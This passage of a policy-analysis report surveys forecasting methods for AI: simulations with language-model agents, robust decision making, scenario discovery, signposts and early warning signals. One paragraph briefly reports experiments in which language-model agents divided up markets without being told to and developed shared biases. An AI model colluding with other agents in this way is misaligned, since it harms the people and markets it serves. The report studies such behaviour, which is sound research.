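Other checks compare the results with patterns from outside the simulation. Adoption in the simulation followed an S-shaped curve, as it often does with new technologies. Firms in digital industries adopted AI about ten rounds earlier than the rest, and large firms usually used it more than small ones, as the team expected from European statistics. These are better tests, but many rules could pass them. Rules A and B both produce S-shaped curves, although one ends with more than three times as many adopters as the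 other.

The simulation also still uses many hand-written numbers. It gives each firm a level of "panic", which by design falls when an insurer pays a claim, so the finding that insurance reduces panic is partly built in. The simulation also holds constant the tendency of insured firms to take more risks, which is one of the most obvious ways insurance could do harm. The results show that insurance could speed up adoption under these assumptions, but they are weak evidence about how much it would do so in a real market.

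### Comparing the agents with people

Yuan and colleagues did not compare their firms' choices with those of real managers. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues made a similar comparison with members of the public. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart, and did not always give the same answer.

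On a standard social survey, the agents matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, the agent gets about 68% right. The agents were less accurate in economic games, where people decide how to share or invest money, and these games are closer to what a model of AI adoption has to simulate. An interview also records what a person thinks at the time, and a break may change people's minds.

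Crises are a harder test. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a game about a confrontation between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed broadly, but differed significantly in particular actions and in overall strategy. The differences depended on which model was used, and on whether it decided for the whole team directly or first wrote a discussion between the players. The players hardly disagreed in these discussions. It made no significant difference whether the instructions described them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

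The newest model in that study was GPT-4o, so current models may do better, but someone would have to repeat the comparison to find out. The lack of disagreement is a serious weakness in a substitute for human exercises. When RAND's groups argued about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines, officials learned from the argument that they had not prepared for that decision.

Few simulations have had even this much testing. In a 2025 critical review, Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg found that most studies with language-model agents rely on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour is believable. They argue that language models may make agent-based models harder to validate, partly because nobody can inspect the rules inside a language model. Believability is an especially poor test of these agents because developers train language models to write plausible text.

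Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that agents in most social simulations have little opportunity to pursue competing aims. Economic simulations do give agents such aims, but are generally small and tightly constrained. A model of an AI race needs real conflicts of interest and room for players to do something unexpected.

### Language models playing their own developers

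One prototype from 2026 simulates a race between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek, with each company played by its own language model. Each turn represents a year. The companies choose up to two of seven actions, such as buying computing power, lobbying their government or reducing a rival's influence. Panels of three language models then check the moves, score the companies and adjust the values of the American and Chinese governments.

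The builders ran dozens of three-turn games. Companies tended to become more open after a fictional breakthrough in understanding how AI models work. They concentrated on gathering resources after a partial nationalisation. Games in which the companies exchanged messages scored higher for general prosperity.

None of this has been validated against real decisions by AI companies, and the builders ask for more runs and proper statistics before anyone draws firm conclusions. The scoring is also partly circular, because Claude, GPT and Gemini are both players and judges. The simulated companies changed their strategies when the builders changed the weight given to the judges' opinion of their conduct. Earlier judges struggled with the arithmetic needed to enforce the rules.

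The rules limit which breaks can occur. The seven actions don't include delaying a training run, so a company can show restraint only by declining to buy more computing power. Nationalisation happens only when the designers schedule it. The simulated companies always tell the truth about their actions, whereas secret cheating was common in the human game Intelligence Rising whenever teams agreed to slow down. A language model may also know little about how its developer's managers decide, since Claude, for example, can draw on what people have written about Anthropic but not on private arguments between its executives.

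### Fewer rules and new sources of error

Language-model agents are appealing mainly because they can respond to situations for which nobody has written a rule. A government could assign them the roles of companies, give them the text of a proposed licensing law, and ask how they would react. One might suggest splitting a large training run into two that each fall below the legal limit. Lawyers and engineers could then check whether the loophole exists.

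Such agents are much harder to use for estimating how likely a break is. If a language model trained on text written after 2020 plays a British firm in March 2020 and behaves realistically, it may be reproducing accounts of what firms did during the lockdown. A fair test needs events from after the model's training. For example, researchers could give an open-weight model released before June 2026 a description of the order against Anthropic, then compare its choices with what Anthropic's customers did.

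Agents that share a language model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ. The average of n agents is then only as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 300 firms and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten.

If the agents are too similar, a simulation can miss a tipping point. Granovetter's crowds with an average threshold of 25 tipped when the standard deviation of their thresholds reached 12.2. If 100 real firms had the same average and a standard deviation of 13, almost all of them would adopt, but a simulation with a standard deviation of 11 would show only a few adopting. Researchers can give the agents descriptions of different personalities, but the sociopaths and pacifists in the crisis game suggest that this may not make the agents different enough.

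Results can also change with the wording of the instructions or the choice of language model, as they did in the crisis game. Repeating a simulation with several models and wordings would show how much these choices matter, but it would cost much more. These simulations are already so expensive that researchers often do only a few runs, whereas Poledna and colleagues did 500.

These objections are weaker when the real decision-makers are also AI agents. Lee and colleagues argue that groups of AI agents deserve study for their own sake, not only as models of human society. They cite experiments in which language-model agents copied confident peers when unsure, and divided up markets without being told to. In other experiments, groups developed strong shared biases even though the individual agents had none. If hundreds of companies let the same language model choose their suppliers, they may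 all switch suppliers on the same day. A researcher can test for this with the software the companies use, and the agents' similarity is then part of what the test needs to capture.

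## Using scenarios, simulations and trends together

Analysts can combine the three methods by using each for a different purpose. Measured trends provide starting values and a default path, which events follow if the trends continue. Scenarios describe mechanisms that could push events off that path. Simulations test whether a scenario's steps follow from how the actors behave.

Suppose a labour ministry wants to know whether banks might suddenly replace most of their clerks with AI agents. At METR's latest doubling time, the longest time horizon would grow from 27 hours to a 40-hour working week in about two months. But the trend doesn't show when a bank will trust an agent with customers' accounts. A scenario writer might propose that banks wait until a large rival replaces its clerks, then follow within months. A modeller could vary how many other banks must act before each simulated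 bank follows, and see whether one bank's decision leads the rest to do the same. If this happens only when several banks are willing to act almost alone, the ministry can ask real banks how many others would have to go first.

The order of work matters. The timing forecasts for *AI 2027*, for example, came too late to change much of the plot. A modeller who knows the desired ending can also adjust the rules until the simulation reaches it, so it is safer to choose the rules, and a range for each setting, before looking at any results.

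### Models as experiments on assumptions

Most of the settings in a model of an AI race are guesses. Such a model can still be useful, as Bankes (1992) explains in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, a RAND study for the US Army. Researchers can rely on a predictive model's forecasts once they have checked it by experiment. When they can't check a model, they should treat each run as an experiment that shows what follows from one set of assumptions, which Bankes calls exploratory modelling.

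Bankes illustrates the usual mistake with a fictional combat simulation. Military leaders want it to be realistic, so the programmers include every detail that might affect a battle. The program grows to several million lines and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. Nobody can run it often enough to find out which inputs matter. It eventually becomes too unwieldy to use, and work begins on its successor.

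Bankes recommends several small models, each designed for one question. The analyst starts with a rough aggregate model, finds which factors could change the decision, and adds detail only to those. The runs serve as evidence for an argument. For example, an analyst might show that one policy beats a second even under assumptions chosen to favour the second. That conclusion can be sound even if no run resembles the real future.

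Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), applied this idea to choosing policies. In robust decision making, officials and other interested people first agree on their goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then model each option under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to find the conditions in which it fails. The group changes the options to deal with those conditions and repeats the process, looking for a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, though it may not be the best policy for any one of them.

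### A water plan in 200 futures

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies water to a fast-growing part of southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and seven times as much recycled water, and did not account for climate change. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND helped the agency test the plan.

RAND built a model of the region's water supply and ran it to 2030 under 200 sets of assumptions about the climate, the cost of imported water and the agency's ability to carry out its plan. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 cases.

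RAND varied six factors and found that costs were high when three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the share of rain reaching underground stores dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced imports more than expected. The agency could therefore concentrate on futures that combined all three.

RAND then compared fixed plans with adaptive ones, in which the agency would check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if the gap passed a set limit. Adding these checks to the original plan cut the failures to about 30. The agency chose an adaptive plan that also expanded recycling and the storage of water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 cases. Lempert and colleagues report that even customers who doubted climate change supported the plan.

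This is good evidence that the method can change a plan and help people agree on it, but weaker evidence that the new plan will work better, because the failures occurred in RAND's model and the account comes from people who developed the method. Counting failures also gives every case equal weight. The drop from 120 to 25 would be most convincing if all 25 were among the original 120, because the new plan would then fail less often however likely each case is.

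The five-year checks suit a drought that develops slowly. If the latest doubling time held, the AI time horizon would double almost 17 times in five years, so an adaptive plan for AI would need checks every few months and measures that officials could take quickly.

Robust decision making can also account for decisions that nobody can predict. After the September 2001 attacks, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress had to decide whether to renew the scheme, and one question was whether it saved taxpayers money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it did not. They had assumed that without the scheme, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

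RAND varied this payment from 0 to 100% of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors. The scheme saved taxpayers money under almost any assumption except the one the two agencies had made. Analysts could treat a government's reaction to an AI accident in the same way. They could test whether a plan still works if the government halts training runs, without having to predict whether it will.

### Finding the runs that end in a break

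Scenario discovery is a search for a simple description of the runs in which a plan fails or a break occurs. Suppose a modeller runs the simulation of ten AI companies 1,000 times with different settings, and safety testing collapses in 200 runs. A search program finds 180 runs with two things in common: companies cut testing when they are less than four months behind, and the regulator takes more than a year to react. Testing collapses in 150 of these 180 runs. *REDS* (2019), a paper on search programs of this kind, gives formulas for two measures of the result:

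coverage = breaks in the region / all breaks = 150 / 200 = 75%

density = breaks in the region / runs in the region = 150 / 180 ≈ 83%

A description with high coverage captures most of the breaks, and one with high density fits few runs that end without a break. Of the 820 runs outside the region, only 50, or about 6%, end in a break.

The usual algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method, starts with all the runs and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one end of a setting's range. Each time, it chooses the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of breaks among the remaining runs. Trimming tends to raise density but lower coverage. A narrower region might hold 100 runs, 95 of them breaks, for a density of 95% but a coverage of only 47.5%. The broader region is better for a planner who wants to guard against most breaks.

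When a model has many settings, the program may find a pattern by chance. The online guide *scenario discovery* describes two checks for this. The modeller can repeat the search on different samples of the runs and estimate the probability that each limit in the description arose by chance.

*The Emergence of Climate Change Mitigation Action by Society* (Greeven, Kraan and colleagues, 2016) applies the technique to an agent-based model of five governments with 100 citizens each. In the model, citizens and governments cut emissions when they expect serious damage, and governments negotiate with one another. The team ran each of 1,000 combinations of settings 100 times. Emissions fell most when the climate was very sensitive, disasters made people want to cut emissions, and governments negotiated cooperatively.

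Greeven and colleagues turned the results into two scenarios, one of strong action and one of weak action. The scenarios came out of the simulation, which reverses the usual order. They acknowledge that the scenarios are not very surprising, and they had themselves set whether governments negotiated cooperatively. They also averaged the 100 runs of each combination, which could hide a rare break.

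### Why 20% of runs is not a 20% chance

In the example of the ten companies, testing collapses in 20% of the runs, but this is not the probability that it will collapse in the real world, because the modeller chose the range of each setting and spread the runs evenly over those ranges. If the modeller doubled the range of one setting and testing never collapsed in the added half, the share would fall to 10% even though nothing in the AI industry had changed.

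To get a probability, someone has to judge how likely the real industry is to be inside the region. If that probability is q, and the runs are representative both inside and outside it, then

P(break) = 0.83 × q + 0.06 × (1 − q)

The chance of a break is about 10% if q is 5%, and about 45% if q is 50%. The accuracy of both figures depends on how accurate the model's rules are.

The formula is often more useful in reverse. If a precaution is worth taking only when the chance of a break is above 10%, officials only need to judge whether the region is more or less than 5% likely. They can investigate that by looking at how companies decide on safety testing and how long regulators have taken to act.

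### Signposts for AI

A signpost is an observable event chosen in advance as a sign that one scenario is becoming more likely. Sarma and colleagues propose two for AI. If AI systems can complete multiweek software projects on their own, or if AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should revise any scenario that assumes slow progress.

Both signposts need more exact definitions. If "multiweek" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, the time horizon would reach that length around May 2027 if it kept doubling at the most recent rate. The stricter horizon, which requires 80% success, was three hours in April 2026 and would reach 80 hours around September 2027 if it doubled equally fast.

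Companies may already have passed the second signpost. By METR's simple formula, Cotra's rough estimate of a tenfold gain in research labour would mean AI was doing 90% of the tasks. But Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026 that people still directed research strategy and came up with new hypotheses. Whether the signpost has been passed could therefore depend on whether one counts the tasks AI does or looks at who chooses the research. Outsiders can't observe either directly, so the RAND team wants companies to track automation in a standard format that they could later share with regulators.

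A signpost is most informative when it is likely in one scenario and unlikely in the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an official puts the probability of a take-off at 10%. Suppose also that AI systems have a 95% chance of completing multiweek projects by the end of 2027 in a take-off and an 80% chance otherwise. Seeing them do so would raise the probability of a take-off only to about 12%. If they had a 60% chance of choosing their own research directions in a take-off and a 5% chance otherwise, seeing that would raise it from 10% to 57%. An impressive event can therefore be a poor signpost if it is also likely without a take-off.

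The multiweek signpost also can't distinguish the British government's Augmented Growth scenario from its Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both. A labour ministry would learn more from how quickly displaced workers find new jobs. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend tying security measures to demonstrated capabilities and economic measures to observed effects on jobs and wages. They add that unemployment insurance and retraining take years to expand, so governments should build that capacity before the losses appear.

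### Should a signpost trigger an automatic response?

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating signposts as "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about their importance when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances.

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues for more commitment. AI companies' safety policies already contain internal triggers, but other companies and governments don't know how each company will respond in a crisis. Mengesha compares this with experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster. When players don't know where the danger begins, their contributions collapse, partly because each expects the others to contribute less.

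Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies file plans for a shared set of scenarios. Each plan would name the event that triggers action, the action and the resources set aside for it. Companies might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Mengesha expects resistance, because such plans limit managers' freedom and false alarms would damage trust in the system.

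The two positions are easier to reconcile for responses that cause little disruption. A government can promise to hold an emergency review within a week of observing a signpost, or to notify its allies, without knowing the details of the situation. It has much more reason to avoid committing in advance to a disruptive measure such as halting training runs. The Californian water agency could commit to more because it had a clear measure of shortage and knew what remedies were available.

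### Probabilities for the branches of a scenario

A conditional forecasting question asks how likely one event is if another happens. Sarma and colleagues recommend such questions because officials can't learn from a plain forecast how their decisions would change the outcome, but they give no worked example.

A forecaster might put the chance of autonomous multiweek projects by the end of 2027 at 60%. The forecaster might then give a US licensing law by the end of 2028 a chance of 30% if the projects happen and 10% if they don't. The overall chance of a law is

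0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 22%

When the projects appear, the forecast rises to 30% without further debate. These questions also let planners keep scenarios that are only plausible while assigning probabilities to the points where the scenarios diverge. But only one branch can be scored, because nobody finds out what would have happened on the other, so testing forecasters requires many short questions with different conditions.

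Conditional forecasts can also mislead about a policy's effect. Suppose a serious AI accident has a 20% chance of happening next year. A licensing law has a 60% chance of passing after an accident and a 10% chance otherwise. The law halves the risk of a later disaster, from 40% to 20% after an accident and from 4% to 2% without one.

A forecaster who knows all these figures will correctly put the chance of a disaster at about 13% if the law passes and 8% if it doesn't. The chance is higher with the law because the law passes mostly in worlds that are already dangerous, but an official might conclude that the law causes disasters. The official can avoid this error by asking for separate forecasts for worlds with and without an accident.

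### Slow recovery as a warning

Some tipping points may give a statistical warning called critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point. A marble in a deep bowl quickly returns to the bottom after a push. If the bowl gradually flattens, the marble rolls further and returns more slowly, until a small push sends it over the edge.

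A simple version of the mathematics is

next deviation = a × current deviation + random shock

The number a is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. Over time, the variance of the deviations settles at σ² / (1 − a²), where σ² is the variance of the shocks. As the system loses stability, a approaches 1.

| Share remaining after one step (a) | Steps to recover halfway | Variance (shocks have variance 1) |
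|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

Researchers can therefore look for rising variance and rising autocorrelation, meaning that each measurement increasingly resembles the one before it.

The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (2026) describes how Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually increased predation by fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until its food web changed abruptly. Variance and autocorrelation rose as the change approached. The researchers knew what to measure and when because they were causing the change themselves.

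The indicators did much worse on ordinary monitoring data. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested them on plankton records from nine lakes in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (2023). Most indicators did no better than chance, even though the team had prepared the data in the way that gave the best results before real changes. Few of the abrupt changes seemed to come from the gradual loss of stability that the method assumes.

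A break can also occur because conditions change too fast for a system to adjust, or because of a large random shock. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) distinguishes these causes from a loss of stability. According to the same paper, indicators tuned to past tipping points can fail on future ones. Even when a system is losing stability, the warning signal may appear only very close to the tipping point, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026).

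Early warning signals can also be false alarms. A system that collapses by chance must first move far from its normal state, and this movement can look like a warning. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that researchers who study only records ending in collapse can find apparent warnings in systems that were not approaching a tipping point.

### Whether AI data meet the conditions

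O'Brien and colleagues list five signs of the kind of transition these indicators are designed for. The change is abrupt, a feedback loop drives it, and it follows a gradual change in conditions. The system has more than one stable state, and it does not return to its earlier state as soon as the earlier conditions return.

AI capability data fit this list badly. A research feedback loop could make progress abrupt, but capability is already growing and has no steady state to return to. An analyst could remove the trend and study what is left, but the lake results depended heavily on how researchers removed the trend. The series are also short. OpenAI's loss series covers 13 models. With 13 evenly spaced measurements, an autocorrelation of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.24, so even a rise to 0.8 could easily be chance.

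Adoption data are more promising, because thousands of firms may settle into a routine and can record their behaviour daily. For example, insurers could track the share of claims that they let AI settle without human approval, and how many days this share takes to recover after a failure. If recovery took longer after each failure, trust might be about to collapse. But this signal would not appear in the example where adoption stops at 50 firms because no firm has the next threshold. An official order to withdraw a model could also arrive without any statistical warning.

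### Attempts to apply these methods to AI

Few people have tried these methods on AI, and most of the work from 2025 and 2026 consists of proposals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends robust decision making for choosing which emergency capabilities a government should build, with a review whenever conditions reach agreed signposts. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that public bodies should not depend on one forecast of progress to 2030. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) proposes that regulators test AI rules in agent-based simulations before adopting them, because companies respond to rules in ways that can move harm elsewhere.

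Some existing simulations do part of such an analysis. The AI Futures Model runs under many sets of assumptions, but its main output is a range of dates, not a comparison of policies. Yuan and colleagues compared two policies, with and without insurance, but only in three pairs of runs.

The AI race model of Han and colleagues is simple enough that one can try the method on it by hand. In a short race, safe development spreads without regulation when 3 × s × (1 − p) is less than 1, where s is the speed of an unsafe developer relative to a safe one and p is the risk of disaster. Nobody knows the true values, but if s ranges evenly from 1 to 3 and p from 0 to 100%, safe development spreads in about 18% of the combinations.

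Suppose a government can either pay for shared safety tools that halve the unsafe developer's speed advantage or fine unsafe developers half their winnings. Safety spreads in 23% of the combinations with the tools and 37% with the fine. The percentages depend on the chosen ranges, but the fine ranks higher regardless, because it cuts unsafe developers' earnings by half and the tools always cut them by less.

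The ranking does depend on enforcement. If inspectors catch only half of the unsafe developers, the average fine drops to a quarter of their winnings. The tools then work better whenever unsafe developers are more than twice as fast as safe ones. Within this model, a government choosing between the policies would learn more from testing its inspectors and measuring how much time safety work takes than from a better estimate of the risk of disaster.
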